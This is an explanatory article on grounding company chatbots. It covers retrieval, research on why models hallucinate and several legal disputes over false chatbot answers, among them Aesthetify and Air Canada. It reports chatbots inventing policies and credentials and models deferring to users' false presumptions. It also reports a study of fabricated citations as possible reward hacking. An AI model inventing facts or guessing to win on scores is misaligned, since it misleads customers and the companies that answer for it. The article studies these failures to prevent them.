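# Keeping a company's chatbot from inventing facts about the company

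## What it means for a company chatbot to be grounded

Many companies use chatbots to answer customers' questions about prices, deliveries, refunds, appointments and staff. These chatbots run on a large language model, a program that learned from an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. Such a chatbot can fluently and politely describe a refund rule that the company never adopted. Researchers call this "hallucination", which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence.

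Any language model can invent facts, but customers take what a company's assistant says as the company's own word. If the assistant promises a free pickup that the company doesn't provide, it has made what looks like an offer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), a paper from the Canadian bank CIBC, gives the example of a financial chatbot that misstates the limits of an insurance policy, which could lead to financial loss and regulatory breaches.

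A company knows the facts about itself or can determine them. For example, someone there set the pickup fee and could have written it down. This makes keeping a chatbot accurate about the company a narrower task than making it accurate about the world. The company can designate certain documents and databases as its approved sources and require the chatbot to base every statement about the company on them. A statement is grounded if it is based on these sources.

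### One question, from the documents to the answer

A customer of an imaginary online mattress shop writes that she has had her mattress for three weeks and has slept on it, and asks whether she can still return it and what the pickup costs. Company chatbots usually answer such questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and gives them to the language model to base its answer on.

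Most of the work happens before a customer writes. The shop chooses its approved sources, such as the return policy, the delivery terms and the product database. A program splits the documents into passages, often about a paragraph long, because the relevant sentence would be hard to find in a whole handbook. It then indexes the passages so that it can retrieve them later. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of RAG designs, describes two ways of doing this. Keyword methods such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Embedding methods use a neural network to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding search for "pickup" will probably find a passage that only uses the word "collection", which a keyword search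 would miss.

*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes four steps for answering a question in the insurance business. The program turns the question into an embedding, searches for the passages closest to it, and inserts them into the prompt, which is the full text the model receives and also includes the company's instructions and the customer's question. The model then writes the answer. Suppose a customer asks a shop about returning a mattress she has slept on, and the search finds a sentence allowing returns within 30 days of delivery, used or unused, but nothing about pickup. The model might answer that she can return the mattress within 30 days even though she has slept on it, and that the shop will pick it up free of charge.

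The usual formula for RAG shows where this can go wrong. If x is the question, y an answer and d a passage, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

with the sum running over the passages. The first factor is the probability that the search selects passage d for this question. The second is the probability that the model writes answer y, given the question and the passage. (Real systems mostly put several passages into the prompt together, but the division of labor is the same.) Better search improves only the first factor. The second still comes from a language model with everything it absorbed in training, and the free pickup came in there.

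### Grounded and true

Part of the shop's answer is sound, so a single verdict on the whole answer would not be very useful. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of how faithfully models answer questions about places, scores each claim separately. A claim is the smallest piece of text that makes an assertion one can check by itself. For example, the study counts three claims in a remark that an area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit. It judges each claim twice, once for where it came from and once for whether it is correct.

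A claim can pass either of those two tests and fail the other. The free pickup is a fabrication, meaning a claim about the company, its people, products, terms or actions that no approved source supports. Suppose the shop cut its return window to 14 days last month but left the old policy page in the index. "Within 30 days" is then grounded, but it is a source error, meaning a false claim that faithfully repeats an outdated source.

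The shop may even happen to collect mattresses for free. Alansari and Luqman's survey gives a similar example, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that is possibly accurate but absent from the reference text. A company should still count a correct guess as a fabrication, because nothing in the system distinguishes it from a wrong one and the next customer may get a different guess.

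The distinction matters because the errors need different fixes. Pesaranghader and Li sort the causes of hallucination into model, data and context, and note that retraining a model is a wasteful way to fix outdated data. When the source is wrong, someone has to correct the page. No change to the model will help, and a model that follows its sources more closely will repeat the error more reliably.

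Supplied passages can steer a model away from an answer it already knows. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) gave false passages to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on questions they had already answered correctly from memory. Both models gave up the correct answer in about 56% of cases. They also gave it up in 38% and 42% of cases when the passages were clean, so the falsehoods themselves account for roughly 15 to 19 points. That is still a considerable influence, and a company wants its documents to have it, provided they are right.

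### Why the right passage is not enough

Retrieval reduces the number of facts a chatbot invents but does not eliminate them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that search in several rounds, cites tests in which legal research tools hallucinated up to 33% of the time, contrary to their vendors' claims. The survey attributes these errors to passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that contradict one another, and models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. The mattress question is an example of the first problem, because the passage covered returns but not the pickup fee.

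A model often fills gaps in a company's information from its training. It has seen thousands of return policies, many with free pickup, so it can easily produce that phrase. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) is the closest test to a company's situation. It gave models reference texts and asked them to advise students. Gemini models mostly kept to the references. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, tended to add details that the references did not contain, and an open-source model often added plausible requirements that nobody had set. That open-source model also ranked high for relevance, so a reader who checked only whether its answers addressed the question would have been satisfied.

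According to earlier work reviewed in *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), models respond inconsistently when a passage they are given conflicts with their training, and they sometimes follow the training. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that even a relevant passage can make small models' answers worse.

A model does not always mix its memory with the passages it is given, though. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) instructed a model to answer only from the passages, then supplied three that were true but off the topic. In all 147 runs the model replied that it lacked the information, even when it clearly had the answer in memory. It named the San Francisco 49ers when asked without passages which team Kaepernick played for, but declined to answer when given the off-topic passages. The strictness lowered its score on this test of general knowledge, where it did about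 six points better with no passages (under a somewhat different instruction). But a company would want the same behavior, because the model's memory is not a reliable source for the company's pickup fee. Mixing varies with the model and the instruction, so a company has to measure it in its own system.

Customers also introduce false claims. Someone who asks whether the free pickup also covers the bed frame assumes there is a free pickup, and the easiest reply accepts that assumption. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that presumed false claims with increasing firmness, on a scale from 0 to 4. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy fell from 78.9% at level 0 to 52.9% at level 4. With reasoning off, GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 72.7% to 15.5%, and a medium amount of reasoning raised its level 4 accuracy only to 29.6%. Part of the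 cause may be that, after initial training, developers refine models by rewarding answers that human raters like. Raters prefer answers that agree with them, according to a review of explanations for hallucination in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

### The case that training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most discussed general explanation, arguing that models guess because they are rewarded for guessing. Three of the researchers were then at OpenAI and one was at Georgia Tech. A revised version appeared in *Nature* the next year.

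Their argument has a statistical half, about the initial training on text. Imagine a test in which a model must sort statements into valid and erroneous, with half of each kind. Generating valid statements is at least as hard as passing this test, and the paper makes the link exact:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that contains errors, err_iiv is its failure rate on the sorting test ("is it valid"), |V| / |E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny, and initial training tends to keep δ small. That leaves roughly twice the sorting error. No pattern lets anyone deduce a stranger's birthday, so the sorting error is large and the model invents dates, even if its training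 text contained no mistakes. In a simplified setting, the rate of invention is provably at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. Country capitals appear constantly in training, and models rarely get them wrong.

A company's facts are much more like people's birthdays than countries' capitals, in that they seldom appear in the text a model is trained on. The pickup fee of one mattress shop may appear on a single web page or on none. If the passages given to the chatbot lack the fee, any figure it supplies from memory is probably a guess. This is a reason to keep the model's memory out of the answer altogether.

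The other half of the argument is that scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and the tenth gave a little. Developers select models by these scores, so models keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval does not remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when a search returns no clear answer.

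*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, adds an experiment. Four leading models of the time answered 4,326 factual questions, first without and then with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would discard it. With one point deducted for each error, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same reversal. The paper proposes stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust. Models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With a stated penalty equivalent to three points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every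 question.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that language models invent facts because of the transformer, the architecture behind current models, rather than because of poor incentives. They say a transformer must always produce a next word, tracks which words go together rather than what is true, and has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. In their view, better incentives could only teach it to say "I don't know" in contexts that resemble earlier ones. As evidence they offer a "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each answer against a structured database and forces the system to decline when the check fails. It let no false answers through on two datasets, one of U.S. rivers and one of philosophers.

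The experiment supports less than Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude from it. A gate that admits only statements that match a correct database will block every false one, whatever caused the model's errors, and the result does not measure how many good answers the gate also blocked. The claim that a model cannot tell when to decline is also hard to reconcile with the 147 refusals in *In RAG We Trust?*, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit inside models that underlies the choice. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that these are learned patterns rather than real knowledge of what the model does not know. That distinction hardly matters to a company, which needs the model to decline every time it should. The negative scores in the *Nature* experiment suggest that models do not always do so.

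The incentive account shows that scoring rules favor guessing, but not that they cause it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this in open models at successive stages of training, with 900 questions and predictions registered in advance. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% after initial training to 56.7% after the later stages. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later models but not in the original ones. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, but it did not, and obedience to the request could explain the other results. Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". Instructions that require an assistant to cite sources may lead it to invent them.

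### A model that never errs, or a system that lets no error out

The review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is barely a language model, but it never hallucinates. A company can learn from this design that reliability comes from limiting what the system will answer.

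A company can require that no fabrication reach a customer, though nobody can currently supply a model that never errs. The model may draft the sentence about free pickup, as long as something stops it before the customer reads it. This requirement applies to the whole system, including the sources, the search, the instructions, any program that checks the draft, and the person who takes over when the assistant declines. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), who work for a vendor of such systems, build their layered design on this idea in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, and Ackermann and Emanuilov's gate takes much the same approach.

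An assistant can meet this requirement by declining every question, so a promise about fabrications means little unless it comes with the coverage, which is the share of customer questions the assistant answers. Checking answers against sources also won't catch errors in the sources themselves. If the mattress shop leaves its old policy page among the approved sources, a system that works as intended will still tell the customer that she has 30 days.

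## What a false answer costs the company

The sums in disputes over company chatbots have been small so far. An airline had to pay a customer about 812 Canadian dollars, a beauty clinic owed a consumer association 260 euros, and a Swiss mobile provider refunded 44 francs. But the clinic also faces fines of up to 250,000 euros under a court order if its false statements reappear, and people still cite the airline's mistake years later. The clinic's case is the most useful to study because its chatbot apparently had sound documents to work from and invented a fact anyway.

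### Aesthetify and the specialists who weren't

Aesthetify GmbH, based in Recklinghausen, Germany, offers beauty treatments such as Botox and hyaluronic acid injections. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. They star in their own reality show, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A chatbot on the company's website answered visitors' questions and offered to book appointments.

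On April 3, 2025, a visitor asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and added that they had the necessary knowledge and experience. When the visitor asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. The visitor then asked simply whether they were specialists, and it said yes, in aesthetic treatments. The chatbot ended every answer by asking whether the visitor would like an appointment.

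All three answers were false. A *Facharzt*, German for medical specialist, is a doctor who has completed recognized further training in a field and passed an examination. Neither director had done so, and two of the three titles don't exist. The answers also differ from one another, as one would expect if the model was guessing.

Aesthetify said a contractor had built the chatbot and given it only the company's website texts and FAQs. The consumer association that later sued could not verify this, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claim about the two directors. If the company's account is right, the chatbot made up the false claim rather than repeating an error in its sources.

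The website may still have contributed to the error. At some point it advertised that other doctors at the company, some of whom have since left, were specialists in dermatology or in plastic, reconstructive and aesthetic surgery. A search for passages about specialists could easily have returned that text, and the model could have applied the title to the directors. This is only an inference, since the court made no finding about the cause and Aesthetify said that nobody could determine it. The explanation also fits the first answer much better than the other two, whose titles have no apparent source.

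The association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent a warning letter a week after the conversation. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once and later brought it back with a new instruction and an output filter. The instruction told the model to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", and the filter suppressed that word in the model's answers. This stopped the false titles, but the filter presumably also blocks true statements about doctors who are specialists, and it does nothing to stop invented prices.

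Aesthetify admitted the error in writing and called it a regrettable technical oversight. But it refused to sign a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the statements, and did not pay the association's 260-euro fee for the warning. The association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favor on every point on May 12, 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25).

The main dispute was over whose statements these were. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers could not be the company's own conduct because it worked autonomously, with no human decision behind them. The court pointed to a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generated contracts from what customers typed in. That software also produced each document without human involvement, and the Federal Court still treated the result as an act of the company behind it. The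 judges in Hamm conceded that the contract generator assembled text people had written in advance, which a chatbot may not do, but they did not think this mattered. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its site and had set its limits, and the easy repair showed how much control the company had. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's account of the case, summarizes the test as whether the company is responsible for the tool and has enough influence over it.

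Once a chatbot's answers count as the company's own conduct, the company's care in setting it up hardly matters. Under German competition law, duties of care matter when a company creates an opportunity for someone else to break the rules, as an online marketplace does for its sellers, but the court held that a chatbot is not a third party. Eckert (2026) explains in *Liability for AI* that a company is responsible for what its chatbot invents even if the chatbot learned exclusively from accurate data.

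The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if liability had depended on whether it took reasonable care. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify knew this, since it advertised the titles of the doctors who had them. It should therefore have expected customers to ask, and expected that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. The fix turned out to be easy, so the company could reasonably have made it before launch. A company can apply this reasoning by listing the questions customers are bound to ask and checking the chatbot's answers before customers see them.

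Aesthetify also argued that the false answers could not have influenced anyone, because users know that AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The court knew of no evidence that users think this way. It believed that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. It added that a company that expected its customers to distrust a chatbot would hardly have installed one. The court cited no research for its view of consumers, so that view is a judge's estimate, but its point about the company's own expectations is hard to answer.

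The court did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes an error with a slanted question, because it found nothing slanted or suggestive in these three questions. Asking which title two people hold does presume that they hold one, and models often go along with false presumptions, but the chatbot had introduced this one itself a moment earlier. A customer who sincerely but wrongly believes that the mattress shop offers free pickup would make a harder case.

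The order forbids the company from describing its directors in these ways when dealing with consumers. Each culpable breach can bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros or, if the fine is not paid, detention, which the two directors would have to serve. The defendant was the company, although DLA Piper writes that the court held the doctors liable. Repairing the chatbot did not prevent the order, because German courts take one violation as a sign that another may follow. Usually only a signed promise with a penalty attached removes that presumption.

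The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions are new. The law firm CMS's entry on the case, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. The case is easy to confuse with a Federal Court ruling from the previous summer that involves the same parties. BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025) reports that the earlier ruling concerned before-and-after pictures in advertising.

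### Air Canada and the 90 days

The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is older and rests on a different legal theory. It was a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website explaining that the policy did not cover requests after travel.

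Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they did not accept.

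The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Under Canadian law, a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that they reasonably relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

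He awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges, which came to $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total was $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he worked from, so the award looks $10 too low.)

The decision does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, though people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT's public release, so the chatbot may well have followed a script. If a person wrote the mistake into that script, it was a source error. The legal result would be the same, because the tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page.

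DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and German cases, taken together, may show courts effectively holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for what chatbots say on their websites. This describes the German case, from Hamm, better than the Canadian one, from British Columbia. The Canadian tribunal required negligence, and found it without examining how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline had offered nothing on the subject. A Canadian company that could document careful testing would have an argument that Air Canada never made. The court hearing it might also feel free to disagree with the earlier decisions, because neither came from a high-level court.

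### Disputes that ended without a judge

In 2026 the dealership BMW Toronto withdrew an offer its chatbot had made, then honored it after a call from the press. Edelstein (2026) describes the case in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, drawing on reporting by the broadcaster CBC. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his car back to the dealer after learning of a large repair bill. He negotiated by text message with "Quinn", not knowing it was a chatbot, and was offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars. A salesperson then called to say the offer was a mistake and the dealer would pay $20,000 at most.

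The odd amount was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car. After a miscommunication by an employee, the chatbot treated it as the price the dealer was willing to pay. The number came from the dealer's own information, but the claim that the dealer would pay it was a fabrication because no source supported it. Checking only whether the figure appeared somewhere in the company's records would not have caught the error.

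No court was involved, although the headline used the word "Forced" and some aggregators reported a court ruling. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought it reasonable to believe that a deal existed, since the chatbot had arranged a meeting and written "let's lock it in today at 3:30". *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, from Ontario's association of used-car dealers (UCDA), takes the opposite view. Giacomelli had responded to the offer by asking for slightly more, and a counteroffer rejects the original offer. The dealer then withdrew the offer before he could accept. The association adds that Ontario law requires a written, signed contract and a registered human salesperson, and it believes the dealership paid to undo the bad press. The association represents dealers and has an interest in this reading, but its point about the counteroffer is ordinary contract law.

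In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, wrote to support because they were logged out when they switched between computers. A bot signing as "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. The reply spread on public forums, where users announced that they were canceling, until a co-founder of the company posted a correction and an apology. The invented rule must have been easy to believe because it plausibly explained why users had been logged out.

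Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (October 2026) describes a more recent case from Switzerland. A father asked the chatbot of the mobile provider GoMo about roaming charges before his daughter left for a language course in France. The chatbot mixed up two pieces of information and told him that her plan included up to three gigabytes. She used much less than that but was billed 44 francs. GoMo at first offered to waive the charge only if she moved to a plan costing five francs more. Its parent company, Salt, refunded the money only after "Espresso", a consumer program of the Swiss public broadcaster, took up the matter.

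BMW Toronto and GoMo both refused at first and gave in once journalists called. That pattern probably reflects how such stories come to light more than how companies usually behave. A company that quietly refunds 44 francs doesn't make the news, and neither does a customer who gives up, so we can't tell from the known cases how often chatbots mislead customers or what a typical error costs.

### Which defenses hold up

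Air Canada and Aesthetify both tried to avoid responsibility for what their chatbots said, and both failed. A 2025 California law, AB 316, now rules out part of this defense. According to DLA Piper, a defendant in a civil suit over harm from an AI system it "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others, so the law does not make a company automatically liable for every false answer. Foreseeability is likely to be the main point of dispute, and the reasoning from Hamm would favor the customer whenever the question was obvious, such as the price of a pickup. DLA Piper knew of no American ruling on a comparable case as of June 2026.

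Blaming the vendor has not worked either. Aesthetify named the contractor that had built, configured and trained its chatbot, but the court replied that a company is responsible for those it hires to do such work. DLA Piper expects that companies may generally be unable to place sole responsibility on a developer or vendor. A company can try to recover its losses from the vendor afterward, but that does not concern the customer. It depends on the company's contract with the vendor, so it is best to settle the question before signing.

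Another defense is that the right answer was one click away. Air Canada's chatbot had linked to the correct page in the same message as the error. The tribunal asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and why a page titled "Bereavement travel" should be more trustworthy than the chatbot. Aesthetify's correct profiles of its doctors did not help it either. Company assistants often link to sources, which helps customers check an answer but does not appear to reduce the company's responsibility for a false one.

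Google made the same argument about its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, and lost. On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim injunction at the request of two publishing companies. In January, a search for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, had produced a summary that began by confirming the suspicion. It then connected the publishers with other, dubious businesses, a connection that appeared on none of the pages it linked to.

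Google argued that sensible users would see from the links that the content came from others and know they had to check it. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by looking further. The same applies to newspapers when a reader sees only the front-page headline. The judges also thought a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check it link by link. They regarded the overview as Google's own statement because it arranged and evaluated the material in its own words and contained claims found on none of the linked pages.

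The ruling concerns a search engine's summaries about other companies, based on other people's websites, and the complaints came from those described in the summaries, not those who had asked. Most of the court's reasons apply more strongly to a company's support chatbot, because it answers questions about the company itself. The judges thought Google could at least compare each summary with the pages behind it, and a company can do this far more easily with a few hundred documents of its own. They also considered but did not decide whether Google had to check a statement only after someone complained, as the publishers had. A company has less need for a complaint to alert it to an error because it already knows its own return policy.

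A warning that answers may be wrong is probably the most common precaution, but courts and tribunals have said little about it in these rulings. Aesthetify relied on what users supposedly know about AI in general. The Munich court noted that the overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, which leaves open what a clear notice would have changed. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage, but never submitted the relevant part, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether such terms could protect it.

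The Hangzhou Internet Court in China did give weight to warnings. In 2025, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. He sued the provider and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise and that the chatbot's promise was not a declaration by the company. It required proof of fault and found none, partly because the provider had displayed warnings about errors and taken reasonable technical steps to improve accuracy.

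A support chatbot differs from that one in ways that matter to the court's reasoning. The provider in Hangzhou had no special knowledge of the campus and could not verify everything users might ask about. A mattress shop chooses its chatbot's subject, has the facts and invites customers to ask. A general warning might still help the shop in a dispute over fault or over whether a customer reasonably relied on the answer, particularly if the question was unusual. It would be a weak defense for false answers about prices and return periods, which the chatbot is there to explain.

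Eckert notes that from August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires that customers be told they are talking to a machine. This would have helped Giacomelli, who was embarrassed to learn that he had been bargaining with a bot. But customers still couldn't tell from the notice which answers are wrong.

### The price of publicity

Nobody has measured what any of these episodes did to sales. The evidence on reputation in the actual cases is anecdotal. Cursor users publicly announced cancellations, but their announcements don't show how many subscriptions the company lost. *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), a September column in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, found that the story of Quinn was still circulating among dealerships months after the event. The story's persistence within the industry doesn't show that anyone bought a car elsewhere because of it.

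In experiments reported in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), the marketing researchers Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi had participants read about brands that had caused harm through either an algorithm's error or a person's. Participants were generally more forgiving when the algorithm was at fault, because they held it less responsible, but they were harsher on the brand when the algorithm seemed more human. A support chatbot with a first name and a friendly manner resembles the more human algorithm, so companies shouldn't count on leniency. The participants also only read about the harm, and customers who receive an unexpected bill may react differently.

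The direct costs are easier to estimate. Suppose the mattress shop's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, one in a thousand includes an invented offer of free pickup, and the shop honors each one for 40 euros. The shop would pay 4,000 euros a year. For many companies this is less than they save by using a chatbot, and a manager who considered only these costs could reasonably decide to accept the errors.

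The cost of a false answer depends on its subject. A wrong pickup fee costs the shop the fee, while a false claim about a medical qualification can persuade someone to have a procedure, and the court in Hamm emphasized that the law is especially strict about health. Even within one business, the amounts vary widely. The gap between Quinn's offer and the dealer's real limit was $7,162.79, nearly nine times what Air Canada had to pay. An average over all answers hides these differences, so a company should look separately at the claims that could do the most harm.

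Unlike a refund, an injunction also creates a lasting obligation. Aesthetify must now keep certain statements from ever reaching a consumer, although a language model may word its answers differently each time. The maximum fine for a violation is nearly a thousand times the 260 euros in the warning letter. A court would probably impose much less for a first violation, and only if the company was at fault, but the company has to guard against violations for as long as it runs a chatbot. Härting points out that a company will usually learn of a violation only after the faulty answer has appeared, and advises acting quickly on complaints.

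Most of these companies could have ended the matter cheaply at the start. Air Canada could have paid the $650.88 instead of offering a $200 coupon, and GoMo could have canceled a 44-franc charge. Aesthetify had a harder choice, because the promise it refused to sign would have carried a penalty for every repetition, and a company that can't be sure what its chatbot will say has good reason to hesitate. Aesthetify ended up with a court order to the same effect and the costs of the lawsuit.

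## Deciding what counts as a fabrication

A company that wants to keep its chatbot from inventing things has to write down what counts as an invention. The definition so far, a claim about the company that no approved source supports, covers the easy cases but doesn't settle whether the chatbot may call a sofa popular, work out a deadline or leave out a fee. If two reviewers judge those cases differently, one will pass an answer that the other fails, and the company can't tell whether a new version of its chatbot is better than the old one.

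### One answer, five claims

An imaginary furniture retailer's approved sources allow returns within 30 days, except for made-to-order goods, and set a collection fee of £45. A customer asks whether she can return her made-to-order sofa, and the assistant replies, "Yes, you can return your made-to-order sofa within 60 days for a full refund, and as a family business since 1962 we collect it free."

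That sentence makes five claims.

| Claim | In the approved sources | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She can return the made-to-order sofa | No returns of made-to-order goods | Fabrication (contradicted) |
| She has 60 days to do so | 30 days | Fabrication (contradicted) |
| She will get a full refund | Nothing on the amount of a refund | Fabrication (unsupported) |
| The retailer has been a family business since 1962 | Nothing | Fabrication (unsupported) |
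| Collection is free | £45 | Fabrication (contradicted) |

Two reviewers could still disagree about the refund claim. One might argue that the sources contradict it, because a customer who can't return a sofa can't get her money back. The retailer can prevent this by telling reviewers to judge each claim only on what it adds, as if the rest of the sentence were correct. The first claim already covers the error about the sofa, so reviewers would judge the third only on whether refunds are full.

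The line about the family business is still a fabrication even if the shop did open in 1962, though someone could then add the date to the assistant's sources.

Reviewers also need to know how finely to split an answer into claims. The table counts details as one claim if a single entry in the sources would settle them all, so "family business" and "since 1962" are one claim because an entry on the company's history would settle both. Other methods split further. A prompt in *FECT* (2025), a study of AI-generated claims about contact-center conversations, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was what annoyed them. Splitting the retailer's answer that way would produce more than five claims, but either rule works if every reviewer uses the same one.

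### Where these definitions come from

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed the test behind these labels, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A reviewer puts "according to the source" in front of a statement and asks whether the result is accurate. For example, "According to the returns policy, collection is free" fails because free collection isn't in the policy.

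A statement's meaning depends on the conversation, so the reviewer first has to use that context to read it as a complete sentence. If a customer asks what it costs to collect a chair and the assistant replies "£45", the claim to test is that collecting the chair costs £45. Rashkin and colleagues asked reviewers whether they understood an answer before showing them the source, because people who have seen the source tend to forgive vague wording. They treat the accuracy of the source as a separate question.

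Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) objected in *FActScore* that giving one verdict for a whole answer treats an answer with one slip like an answer that is mostly wrong. They broke biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even a sentence was often too large a unit for one verdict.

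Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, applied the same idea to retrieval-augmented generation. Their measure, called faithfulness, is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements in the answer and |V| is the number that the retrieved passages support. The retailer's answer scores 0 out of 5. If only the collection fee had been wrong, it would have scored 0.8. The measure is still in use, for example in *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the programming language R.

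Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their score: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't conflict with itself. These hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps them. They hold less well for a company, where a collection fee matters more than a founding date and an old returns page may contradict the new one. A company therefore needs written rules for deciding when a source supports a claim, how much each fact matters, and which source to follow when two conflict.

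Recent work often goes back to judging the whole answer, but still checks its individual claims. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fails an answer if a single informative claim in it lacks support. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a working support assistant, counting a response as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that reviewers can't attribute to the support articles retrieved for it.

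If the search misses the page with the collection fee and the model correctly guesses £45, LinkedIn's rule would count the answer as a hallucination because the page wasn't retrieved, while a rule that considers all approved sources would not. The customer got the right fee, so the retailer can reasonably let the answer pass, but it should still record such cases as lucky guesses.

### Kinds of fabrication

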